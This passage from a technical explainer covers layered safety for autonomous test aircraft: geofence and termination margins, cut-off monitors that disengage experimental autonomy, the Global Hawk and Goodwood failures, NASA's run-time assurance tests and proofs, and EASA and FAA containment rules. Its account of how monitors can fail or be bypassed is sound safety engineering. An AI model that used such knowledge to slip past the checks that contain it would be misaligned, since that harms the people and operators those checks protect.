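| Termination line | 180 m | The officer's reaction, the fall and the position error |
| Autopilot's geofence | 310 m | 130 m for the autopilot's turn, so that a working autopilot does not lead to termination |
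| Cut-off's trip threshold | 440 m | 130 m for the recovery turn, so that a working cut-off does not trip the autopilot's geofence |
| Edge of the autonomy's planned routes | 490 m | 50 m for gusts and steering errors, so that flying along the edge does not cause nuisance trips |

In this arrangement, the cut-off's safety limit is the autopilot's geofence. The autonomy can plan routes in a square 1,020 metres on each side, which is 26% of the cleared land.

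A jet at 250 knots needs 2.3 kilometres for each turn. Two turns would take 4.6 kilometres from every side of a 10-kilometre square, leaving the autonomy an area less than a kilometre wide in the middle, even before the team added a termination gap.

The team can recover much of this space if the autopilot's geofence predicts the turn it would command, as some safety monitors do. Once the cut-off has started to turn the aircraft, the room needed to finish the turn shrinks every second, so the geofence should not trip. The two thresholds then need to be separated only by the distance flown in one reaction delay, plus position error. That distance is 50 metres for the small aircraft and about 350 metres for the jet.

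*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (AAIB, 2021), a report by Britain's air accident investigators, describes a much simpler set of boundaries. In July 2019 an Australian company demonstrated a 95-kilogram quadcopter at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. A remote pilot flew it by hand, so no autonomy was under test. The display area measured about 90 by 450 metres, with a 45-metre buffer on the spectators' side and a viewing platform 30 metres beyond the buffer. The aircraft had no satellite positioning, so it had no geofence. The only protection after a loss of control was a kill switch that cut power to the flight controller.

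At its maximum permitted height of 20 metres and speed of 11 metres a second, the quadcopter would take about two seconds to fall and would travel 22 metres. The AAIB calculated that someone would have to operate the switch within 2.1 seconds to keep the wreckage inside the buffer, and within 4.8 seconds to keep it short of the platform. European guidance published after the flight assumes a reaction time of two seconds, so the buffer was barely wide enough.

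But the pilot reached 25 metres a second. At that speed the quadcopter would have travelled 50 metres after losing power, farther than the buffer's width even with an instant reaction. A gap between boundaries is wide enough only up to the speed its designers assumed, so the system should monitor that speed as a limit too.

### When layers act together or in the wrong order

If the team in the worked example mistakenly placed the autopilot's geofence 460 metres inside the cleared land, the geofence would act before the cut-off. The autopilot would turn the aircraft home safely, but the monitor would not have disengaged the autonomy, so the software could steer for the boundary again as soon as someone cleared the geofence alarm. If the flight was meant to test the cut-off, the team would have tested the autopilot instead and might not notice.

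The two layers can also conflict when both respond to the same event. For example, a monitor might respond to a lost link by sending two drones to separate holding points, as the TACE Watchdog can, while their autopilots respond by returning to a shared launch point. An autopilot in return mode may ignore the monitor's waypoints. The drones would then converge on the launch point, even though the separate holding points were meant to keep them apart.

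One layer can also prevent another from working. If a jet's recovery assumes 45 degrees of bank but its autopilot caps bank at 30 degrees, the turn radius grows from 1.7 to 2.9 kilometres. The jet would then cross the boundary even though the monitor tripped on time. Envelope limits therefore have to leave room for every recovery action, and the team should calculate each recovery with those limits applied.

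The most expensive mistake is to place the termination line too close to the autopilot's geofence. If the line is only 50 metres beyond the geofence, an aircraft that needs 130 metres to turn would be lost even though it was already recovering.

A document change can also reverse the order. At Edwards, range safety requirements for an unmanned aircraft can be in a document attached to the test package. Demsher notes that the team may update this document during testing without automatically having to amend the package. According to the handbook, teams should state in the safety plan which changes do require an amendment. A team that keeps the termination line in one document and the trip thresholds in another could change one without checking the other, so it is safer to keep all the distances in a single table.

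### NASA's tests of ranked responses

NASA's urban drone programme has tested how an independent system should choose between responses when several hazards arise at once. The safety software only logged its decisions in March 2022 but later took control of the aircraft. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 61 logging-only flights from August 2021 to July 2022 and another 54, up to October 2023, in which the software could command the autopilot.

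The drone ran the software on research computers separate from its commercial autopilot. It flew over an empty range to which the team had added virtual buildings and crowds. The software ranked its responses by urgency.

| Hazard | Threshold | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor navigation | Six satellites, or 10 m of position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
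| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Signal below a minimum level | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | Within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |

A fifth hazard, loss of control above people, had no fixed response, because the software chose one from its estimates of the risk.

Before any command reached the autopilot, another program checked that the autopilot could carry it out. Landing was always allowed. Hovering required good position and velocity data, and flying to a landing place also required valid coordinates for that place. Resuming the planned route required the pilot's permission, given through the throttle setting. The program never had to refuse a command in flight, so the evidence that it would comes from laboratory tests.

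The pilot could also block all commands from the research computers by opening a relay. On one flight, the pilot left this relay open while the drone flew between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd. The software was already issuing landing recommendations once a second, so the drone began to descend as soon as the pilot closed the relay. The pilot took over again within seconds. Anyone reconnecting a safety layer in flight should first check what it is about to command.

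This response would have brought the drone down among the people it was meant to protect, as would the battery limit that called for a landing over a crowded area.

In another flight, the research software acted on six hazards and the autopilot acted on a seventh. The team expected the software to order a hover as the drone approached a virtual building. Before that happened, the radio link carrying data to the ground station weakened, and the autopilot's fail-safe started flying the drone to a landing place. The research software monitored a different link, the one from the pilot's controller. The pilot opened the relay, made the drone hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover.

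The 54 flights are good evidence that an independent system can detect several hazards, rank them and make a commercial autopilot respond. They provide less evidence about what happens after the autopilot responds, because the pilot usually took over soon afterwards. In the seventh event, the autopilot and the independent system might have called for different actions, and a person settled the matter. Without a pilot, the system would need a rule for resolving such conflicts.

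Every response also relied on the same unassured autopilot. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need a separate, highly assured controller for cases where the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls crewed F-16s out of dives, is the best-known collision avoidance layer. It combines a stored map of terrain heights with the jet's navigation data:

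1. It reads the jet's position, speed and attitude.
2. It finds the highest terrain near the jet's predicted path.
3. It simulates its roll and pull-up from the jet's current state.
4. If the simulated path only just clears the terrain, it flies the recovery.
5. It returns control once the jet is clear.

The system acts late on purpose because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply. It still needs some clearance to cover errors in the map and in the jet's position, and this clearance can cause nuisance trips. If a pilot plans to cross a ridge at 300 feet and the system requires 350, the jet will pull up every time, even though the pilot is in no danger.

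According to Sandboxx, unnecessary pull-ups irritated pilots so much that they switched the system off, which slowed its introduction. Their reaction was understandable, because a sudden 5g pull-up can ruin an attack run or carry a jet up into an enemy's view. But switching the system off also removed its protection in a real emergency. Engineers later improved the system, and pilots grew used to it.

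Nobody on board an uncrewed aircraft feels the collision avoidance system's pull-up, but engineers can still disable the system to keep it from interrupting their test points. A team that relies on it as a layer of protection should check before take-off that it is on, and plan the flight differently if it is off.

If collision avoidance acts while a test aircraft is recovering from a geofence breach, it has to give control back to the recovery, because returning it to the autonomy would undo the disengagement.

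### Flight termination and the Global Hawk

In a commanded termination system, the range safety officer operates a panel on the ground, a transmitter sends a coded signal, and a receiver on the aircraft triggers the device that ends the flight. An automatic system may act without an order when the aircraft crosses a boundary or has lost the termination signal for too long. Marzolf (2025) notes that autonomous termination systems have become standard equipment in US space launches and argues that military test ranges need a similar change in approach, since the aircraft and weapons they test have outgrown the existing infrastructure.

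A commanded termination system can fail by acting on someone else's order. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft worth $45 million, was working normally over China Lake in California, at 41,000 feet according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that it then shut down its engine, erased classified data, set its flaps for a spiral and dived into the desert.

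The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 kilometres away, where another team was testing a termination transmitter for later Global Hawk flights. Flight International reports that the Air Force required ranges to coordinate their frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas. The Global Hawk's programme manager told Norris, "we were high enough that we received their signal". The horizon is about 400 kilometres away from 41,000 feet, compared with about 60 kilometres from 300 metres, so a coordination zone that suits low-flying drones is far too small for this aircraft.

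NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) adds that the aircraft received both the command that arms the system and the one that destroys the vehicle. Requiring two commands protects against a stray pulse or a single accidental action by the operator, but it gave no protection here because the test at Nellis included both commands.

The Global Hawk case shows that an aircraft must be able to verify that a termination command is meant for it. No other layer could have helped, because termination is designed to override them all.

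The accident led the Air Force and NASA to work on encrypted termination commands. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, explains that the older systems sent unencrypted commands, using either a short sequence of three radio tones or a pattern drawn from a larger set of tones. The replacement sends an encrypted digital message. By March 2011 it had supported about 40 ground tests and 40 flights without a failure. That record is encouraging, but it includes too few trials to establish a very low failure rate.

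Tow's diagram of the newer design also shows two receivers on the aircraft, each with its own safety device, and separate power supplies. Extra logic monitors the power and the received signal and issues a fail-safe command only if both are lost, so a brief radio fade alone would not bring down the aircraft.

### The kill switch at Goodwood

The kill switch for the quadcopter at Goodwood had its own battery and radio frequency, as a termination system should. But when the pilot lost control about a minute after take-off and told a colleague to use the switch, it had no effect.

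When the quadcopter lost its link, its flight controller levelled the aircraft and kept the last throttle setting, which happened to be a climb. The quadcopter rose to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When the battery ran down, the aircraft fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its operating area, but nobody was hurt.

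The AAIB could not establish why the switch failed, partly because the aircraft carried no recorder. The switch had passed a check before take-off. But the box that held both the switch and the flight controller came from another aircraft, which had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected the circuits since. A single shock can damage both systems if they share a box, even if they have separate batteries and radios.

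Two design choices made the failure dangerous. The switch sent no signal back to the ground, so the crew could not see that it had stopped working. Its relay also left the flight controller powered if the switch failed, because the company wanted the pilot to be able to keep flying. The investigators concluded that it would have been safer to wire the relay the other way, so that a failed switch cut the power while the aircraft was still over cleared ground. They also favoured operating the switch automatically when the control link dropped.

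The company's wiring might be the better choice for an expensive aircraft over an empty desert. Suppose the kill switch fails on one flight in 200 and the control link on one in 100, and the failures are independent. The company's wiring then causes a fly-away only when both fail, or once in 20,000 flights. The reversed wiring prevents that fly-away but crashes the aircraft once in every 200 flights. Goodwood, however, was beside a town of 27,000 people and about a mile from an event with 35,000 visitors, so a crash on cleared ground was clearly preferable to a fly-away. It is also doubtful that the failures are independent when both systems share a box.

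The lesson from Goodwood is that the crew must know immediately if the termination system fails, and the team must decide in advance what the aircraft will do then. If the aircraft regularly sent a signal confirming that the system was powered and receiving, the crew could land when the signal stopped, before they needed the system.

### What the ranges require

The common US standard for these systems is the Range Safety Group's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319), whose current edition is 319-25. The organisations behind it include the test wings at Edwards and Eglin, several Army and Navy ranges, and NASA.

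Not every drone needs a termination system. At Edwards, Demsher explains, the safety review may let a remotely operated aircraft fly without one if its hazard footprint always stays within the land boundaries of the base's restricted area and it does not endanger range equipment, populated areas or sensitive areas. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second for 10 minutes can travel only 9 kilometres in still air, so a large range may contain it whatever its software does, but a jet with an hour's fuel can fly too far to qualify on this basis.

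Ranges generally also assess the risk themselves. If a range rates it higher than the test team's review board did, the team has to tell the board and the approving commander, and the board may have to meet again.

If an Edwards unit flies a test through public airspace to the Navy's range at Point Mugu, the approving commander at Edwards accepts the risk to the public until the aircraft enters Point Mugu's airspace, and the Point Mugu commander accepts it from there. The team also needs to decide which transmitter can terminate the flight at each stage and confirm that the aircraft can receive the termination signal along the whole route.

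### Layers on the new uncrewed fighters

The two aircraft in the first round of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, divide their software in a way that suits a cut-off. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), an official distinguishes "flight autonomy", the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from "mission autonomy", which carries out tactics. These correspond roughly to the autopilot and the autonomy under test.

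Separating the mission software from the flight controls lets the Air Force change the software quickly without touching the controls. Testers hope to fly, report a problem and have improved software the next day. Collins Aerospace supplies the mission autonomy for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents these pairings as evidence that mission software need not be tied to one aircraft.

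The aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for integrating both kinds of software, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. One company is therefore responsible for the connection between them, which is where a cut-off would sit. Separate software makes a cut-off possible, but the published accounts do not describe one there or explain how it would rank against the autopilot's limits and flight termination.

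Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives in flight, and the drone's software interpreted and carried them out. Such directives should enter at the top layer. If the pilot sent the drone outside its permitted airspace, the cut-off and the layers below it should still apply, because a pilot busy with another aircraft can make mistakes about boundaries.

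The programme's only published crash began in a lower layer. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident jointly, technical authorities endorsed a software fix, and flights resumed on 21 May.

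General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but it was built for long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could fly high-load manoeuvres without overstressing the aircraft. The company's president told Trimble that the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights.

Disengaging the mission autonomy would not have corrected this fault, because the same autopilot would have flown the recovery. Wrong weight data can also make other protections ineffective. If an aircraft is 20% heavier than its autopilot assumes, it stalls at a speed about 10% higher than the autopilot calculates, so a minimum-speed limit based on the calculated speed could let it stall.

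A team using a new autopilot therefore has to test the autopilot's protections before relying on them when the autonomy breaks a safety limit. It can first fly the recovery actions under a remote pilot's control, and before each take-off compare the autopilot's estimate of weight and balance with ground measurements. Until the autopilot has been shown to be reliable, the public is protected mainly by where the aircraft flies and by the termination system.

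## How is the cut-off itself shown to work?

A cut-off has to work on the rare occasions when the autonomy is about to break a limit, so a long run of uneventful flights is almost no evidence that it works. A test team has to show that the monitor detects every violation it is meant to detect, that the switch changes the source of commands, that the recovery action succeeds from every state in which the monitor can trip, and that no fault in the autonomy can disable any of these parts.

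| What the team must show | What F3269 asks of the designer | A test that could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects every violation | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state | Replay flight paths that cross each limit at many angles and speeds |
| The switch works | Exactly one source of commands at any time, which only the monitor can select | Send different commands from the two sources and record which ones reach the autopilot |
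| The recovery succeeds | Have commands ready on selection and keep the aircraft within its bounds | Start the recovery from the fastest and most steeply banked state possible |
| The autonomy cannot disable the rest | Detect and handle failures of the trusted parts (separating them is only a recommendation) | Crash or overload the autonomy's computer, then cross a limit |

### From a written requirement to a flight

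F3269 contains no pass-or-fail tests. ASTM tells designers to derive requirements from the standard, write them into the specification of the larger system and verify them there. Two teams can therefore both comply after very different amounts of testing. A requirement to "detect misbehaviour" becomes testable only when the team states which limit it means, how quickly the monitor must react and how many false alarms are acceptable. The standard recommends specifying the false alarm rate, so some tests must check that the monitor does not trip when no limit has been broken.

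Timing is the easiest requirement to put into numbers. ASTM's 2017 edition divides the response into the time for sensor data to arrive, for the monitor and switch to decide, for the recovery function to start acting, and for the aircraft to respond. For the small aircraft whose geofence margin allowed for 2.5 seconds of delay, the team might allot 0.3 seconds to the data, 0.2 to the decision and 2 to starting the recovery and rolling into the turn. If the data take 0.6 seconds instead, the margin is 6 metres short at a ground speed of 20 metres a second, and the team knows that the data delay is the part to fix.

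Simulation is the only practical way to try the recovery from thousands of starting states. For example, combining 36 headings, 5 speeds, 7 bank angles, 8 wind directions and 3 wind strengths gives 30,240 runs. At a minute each, they would take 21 days to fly, but a computer running at 100 times real speed would finish them in about five hours. The most useful result is a list of the runs that came closest to the limit, because those are the ones worth flying. But if the simulator leaves out the real autopilot's cap on bank angle, every run can succeed and the real aircraft can still cross the boundary.

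Bench tests replace the simulated parts with real ones. *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out a detailed test sequence for flight termination systems, much of which would suit a cut-off. It specifies at least 10 activations on the bench, 10 after installation and 20 in flight. For an automatic system, the testers supply the data that would trigger it in the air, such as a position outside the boundary. In the flight tests, the drone flies straight and level, towards or away from the transmitter and then at right angles to that line. It flies at the lowest and highest heights it will use, with some activations at the greatest distance. The system doesn't have to cut the engines each time, because a recorder can store the signal instead. Tests of a cut-off don't need this substitute, because the aircraft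 flies on after disengagement and the testers can watch the whole recovery.

EASA's rule about failures is worth copying. After any failure, the team must find and record the cause, justify any change and start again from the bench tests. This prevents a team from repeating an unreliable test until it happens to pass.

The autonomy is usually healthy during ordinary activations of the cut-off, so the team has to create faults in the autonomy to learn whether they can disable the cut-off. It can freeze the autonomy's program, let it use up its processor and memory, flood the data link, send values that are not numbers, or cut the power to its computer, each time while the aircraft or a simulation of it heads for a limit. The team should also freeze the monitor to check that the switch disconnects the autonomy by default. EASA expects a termination system to survive out-of-range voltage and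 reversed polarity from the aircraft's power supply.

Hardware can also break after passing a test. The kill switch at Goodwood passed its pre-flight check and then failed during the flight. EASA asks for a ground check before the first flight of each day at a site, and for a way for the pilot to see if the system becomes unavailable.

Testers deliberately break a safety limit in flight only after the other tests, because doing so endangers the aircraft if an earlier step missed something. Flight adds wind, vibration, real radio delays and the aircraft's true handling, which the earlier tests can only imitate.

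### What NASA proved with Plaidypvs

A formal proof covers every state that a mathematical model allows, while even 30,240 simulations cover only the states that someone chose to simulate. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues applied formal proof to three drone operations at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their tool, Plaidypvs, handles models that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a switch of controller. It works inside a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

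The model of the cut-off is short:

```
repeat any number of times:
    if M holds:      run α, checking M at least every τ seconds
    if M is false:   run β
```

Here α is the autonomy, β is the recovery function, and M is the condition under which the monitor leaves the autonomy in control. S stands for the safety limit, which must always hold. The user of the proof also supplies a handover condition H, which describes the states in which the recovery may have to start. The team proved once, for any α and β, that S always holds if three statements are true:

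1. At the start, S is true, and so is either M or H.
2. If the autonomy starts from a state in which S is true, and the monitor checks M at least every τ seconds, S stays true. Whenever M has become false, H is true.
3. If the recovery starts from a state in which H is true, S stays true for as long as the recovery runs.

The statement about the autonomy is the difficult one to prove, because the autonomy may do anything between two checks. The proof needs a bound on how far the autonomy can take the aircraft in τ seconds, but it doesn't need the autonomy's code, so a neural network needs no special treatment. A second version of the rule lets the monitor return control to the autonomy.

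The sampling interval τ enters each of the three operations in a different way.

| Operation | Recovery action | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| One drone follows another | Brake at rate A to the minimum speed | τ ≤ (Vmax − Vmin) / A |
| Two drones meet head-on | Accelerate sideways at rate A until they are a distance D apart | τ < √(2D / A) |
| A fixed-wing aircraft stays inside a circle | Turn until it faces the centre, then fly there | A warning ring at least as wide as the distance flown in τ, plus 2R |

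If the following drone flies at 5 to 15 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its monitor must check the gap at least once every 5 seconds. The team discovered that they needed this limit while constructing the proof. Most monitors easily meet it, since they check several times a second.

The geofence gives a more useful requirement. The autonomy may fly anywhere in an inner circle, and the recovery takes over in a ring around it. The aircraft may leave the inner circle just after a check, so it can travel v·τ into the ring before the monitor notices, where v is its highest possible speed. The recovery always turns anticlockwise. An aircraft flying clockwise along the edge would first swing outwards by up to a full turning diameter, 2R. If a range allows a ring of width w, the longest safe interval is

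τ = (w − 2R) / v

For an aircraft with a 40-metre turn radius and a top speed of 15 metres a second, a 100-metre ring allows a delay of (100 − 80) / 15, or about 1.3 seconds. A satellite receiver that stopped updating for 2 seconds would exceed this limit, which is a good reason for the monitor to treat old data as a trip. The inner circle must also have a radius of at least about 160 metres for this aircraft. If it were smaller, the centre could lie inside the turning circle, and the aircraft would go round without ever facing it.

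The proof holds only for a geofence model that ignores height and wind, and assumes that the recovery turns at exactly the set rate and that the monitor reads the true position. With ten checks a second, a ring of 82 metres would be enough under these assumptions. The earlier margin for the same aircraft, which allowed for wind, delay and position error, was about 130 metres. A team can add these terms to the model and prove the result again, but the prover cannot detect terms that are missing.

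Some of the formulas printed in the article also do not match its argument. In the example of one drone following another, a hand calculation for the speeds above gives a required gap of the minimum distance plus 10τ + 25 metres, because the drones may close at 10 metres a second until the next check, τ seconds later, and braking takes another 25 metres. The printed formula simplifies to the minimum distance plus 25 − τ² metres, which would allow a smaller gap when checks are less frequent. In the geofence example, the printed handover condition covers the whole outer circle, but an aircraft at the edge and heading outwards could not turn back in time. The prover checked the published computer files, not the article, and the files may state both conditions correctly, so an engineer should take the conditions from them.

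A proof of this kind also leaves out the physical switch, the wiring and the program that runs on the aircraft. Slagel and colleagues set aside the difficulties of building such a system. The proof is strong evidence that the logic and the margins fit together, but bench and flight tests have to show that the switch, wiring and program work.

### What a perfect but short record proves

Suppose the cut-off works in every flight test. If its true chance of failing in a trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

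p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Guardrails filter on the crewed X-62A completed all 14 of its test points. That count alone is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five. If the autonomy broke a limit on one flight in 10, a filter with that rate would fail to stop it on about one flight in 50. This calculation is not possible for the first TACE flights because the published account does not give the number of trips.

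A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to about 470. If the team fixes the fault and counts only the trials after the fix, the count restarts from zero.

EASA accepts 40 successful activations as evidence that a termination system fails less than 1% of the time, though 40 successes alone show only that the rate is probably below 7%. The rest of the confidence comes from the design, because EASA also requires the system to be separate from the flight controls, and the separation to be simple enough for an inspector to verify. Combining the two kinds of evidence is reasonable, since a simple relay that has worked 40 times is more credible than a learned controller with the same record.

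EASA also asks for one installed system to be activated as many times as its owner expects over its life, including routine checks. These trials all use the same unit under similar conditions, so they are evidence that the unit will not wear out, but not that the design can cope with varied violations.

The formula assumes that the trials randomly sample the situations in which the cut-off will have to act. But engineers choose the test points in advance, the flights usually take place in good weather with an alert crew, and the autonomy breaks the limit in a way that somebody programmed. Real violations come from mistakes that nobody foresaw. Test points can also be harder than real violations, as when a pilot keeps trying to cross a boundary for minutes. The calculated bound could therefore be too low or too high, and the test record alone is not enough to tell which.

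The trials are rarely independent either. Fourteen trips on one afternoon share the same receiver, wiring and stored limits. A mistake in any of these could spoil all 14 or go unnoticed in all of them, so the afternoon might count as little more than one trial of those parts.

A team can improve on this by drawing its test conditions at random. It could list the ranges of speed, bank angle, heading and wind in which the autonomy may fly, have a computer pick the combinations, and fly them all, including the awkward ones. The bound would then apply to the listed conditions but not to any others. In simulation, 3,000 random runs are practical, and the bound of 0.1% applies to the simulated aircraft. The team then has to show in flight that the real aircraft behaves like the simulated one, which takes far fewer trials than measuring a small failure rate directly.

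### Faults that the tests can miss

A navigation fault that affects both the monitor and the autonomy can go undetected in every test above, because the test equipment normally gives the monitor a correct position. EASA requires an automatic termination system to take its position from a different source than the one that guides the drone, but accepts two sources that use the same technology.

Two receivers can be less reliable than a simple calculation suggests. If each gives an undetected wrong position on one flight in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both do so on one flight in a million. If 5% of the errors have a common cause, such as jamming, both are wrong on about one flight in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. The team can test for this on the bench by feeding the same false signal to both receivers and seeing whether any consistency check detects it.

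Wrong limits are harder to find, since a monitor that correctly enforces the wrong line will pass its tests. Suppose a range map gives a corner of the boundary as 34 degrees 6 minutes north, and someone types 34.06 instead of 34.10. The corner moves by about 4.4 kilometres. Replayed flight paths will trip the monitor at the stored line, and the testers will expect this if they drew the paths from the same file. A second person should therefore enter the limits from the range's own map, and software should compare the two versions.

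The 2021 edition of F3269 is meant to let developers upgrade the autonomy with as little change to the approval as possible, but this works only while the assumptions about the autonomy hold. NASA's geofence proof treats the autonomy as a black box but assumes a maximum speed. If a new version flies at 20 metres a second instead of 15, the turn radius at the same bank angle grows from 40 metres to about 70, and the ring is too narrow even though the monitor hasn't changed. It is safest for the trusted software to enforce each assumption, for example by capping the speed command. Otherwise the team has to check the assumptions at every update.

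The trusted software also changes, and those changes require new tests. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) is meant for cases where conventional aviation processes may be stricter than the risk of the operation justifies. It could suit the monitor on a small drone flying over empty land, but it would be harder to defend on a jet.

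Another gap arises when no one has flown the recovery at the edge of its range. Most teams first try a recovery from gentle, level flight, but the worst case might be top speed, a steep bank towards the boundary, a tailwind and a full fuel load. Teams can test a geofence recovery at the aircraft's true limits at relatively low cost by drawing the boundary well inside the real airspace.

The team can also raise an altitude floor for testing, but the thinner air changes the recovery. At 10,000 feet the air is about a quarter thinner than at sea level, so an aircraft at the same indicated airspeed flies about 16% faster and needs about 35% more room to pull up at the same load factor. A successful recovery at height is therefore some evidence that the aircraft would also recover at a lower floor. Structural limits cannot be moved, so the team has to approach them in steps, compare the measured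 loads with the predicted ones each time, and stop if they diverge.

### What civil authorities ask for

Civil authorities are more concerned with how likely a drone is to leave its area than with why it does. In Europe, operators assess riskier flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted version 2.5 and kept the version 2.0 text in force. National practice varies, and Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) set 31 March 2026 as the last day for new applications under the older version.

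An operator first rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. Under EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the two ratings give a "specific assurance and integrity level" (SAIL) from I to VI, which represents the confidence needed that the operation will stay under control. A small drone over cleared ground in reserved airspace can fall into SAIL I, the least demanding level, whatever software it carries. For an experimental autonomy, the important step is therefore the next one, containment, because it covers the neighbouring land and airspace.

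The European scheme surrounds the planned flight area with a contingency volume, where the drone should recover by turning back, and then a ground risk buffer, where flight termination should bring it down if turning back fails. According to EU Drone Port, version 2.5 has low, medium and high levels of containment requirements. EASA also relaxed some of these requirements.

Drones that fly close to densely populated areas or airports need "enhanced containment", unless they already have approval for high-risk environments, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for "enhanced containment" provisions* (2022). No single failure may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Up to SAIL II, the operator may declare, without an EASA design review, that the termination system meets the 2022 design checklist and has passed the tests. The checklist suits drones up to about 3 metres across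 and predates SORA 2.5. For more demanding operations, the authorities also look at the drone's design. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III*, EASA was extending declarations to SAIL III in 2025, with particular attention to design changes, while SAIL IV still requires its own design verification. A European standard for termination systems, CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), went to a formal vote in April 2026.

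EASA's numbers show what a test autonomy changes. At SAIL II, EASA assumes less than one loss of control per 100 flight hours and supposes that at most one in 10 of these would take the drone out of its area. That makes less than one exit per 1,000 hours. If the termination system fails less than one time in 100, the drone enters neighbouring land less than once in 100,000 hours. (EASA writes the last failure rate per flight hour, but the multiplication makes sense only if it is the chance of failing when needed.)

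The one-in-10 assumption is reasonable for a drone that tumbles out of control, but not for experimental software, which can fly a working drone over the boundary. Suppose the software would do this once in 10 hours. With only the termination system to stop it, the drone reaches neighbouring land once in 1,000 hours, which is 100 times too often. Adding a cut-off that fails one time in 100, independently of the termination system, brings the rate back to the original once in 100,000 hours. Showing that the cut-off is this reliable would take the 300 trials calculated above, or fewer if its design is simple and separate.

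The United States has no equivalent in force for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed one, Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (August 2025). DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a proposed permit for flight testing, limited to drones of up to 1,320 pounds and the lowest population category. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December, four days before the deadline, that the final rule was still under federal review. Until it takes effect, operators generally need individual permission for such flights.

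A military range review, such as the one at Edwards, covers one particular test. The range can make up for a weak cut-off with empty land, a chase aircraft or an officer at a termination panel, and the approving commander may knowingly accept a system that nobody has proved reliable. A civil operator has to meet criteria written in advance for a whole class of flights, often near people who have no part in the test. In Norway, the resulting permit lasts two years.

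Approval under one system therefore does not carry over to the other. The TACE Watchdog at Edwards, which seems to have used the aircraft's own telemetry, would need a separate source of position data to trigger termination under EASA's checklist. A drone can also pass all of EASA's termination tests without anyone trying to disengage its autonomy, because those tests cover only the system that ends the flight.
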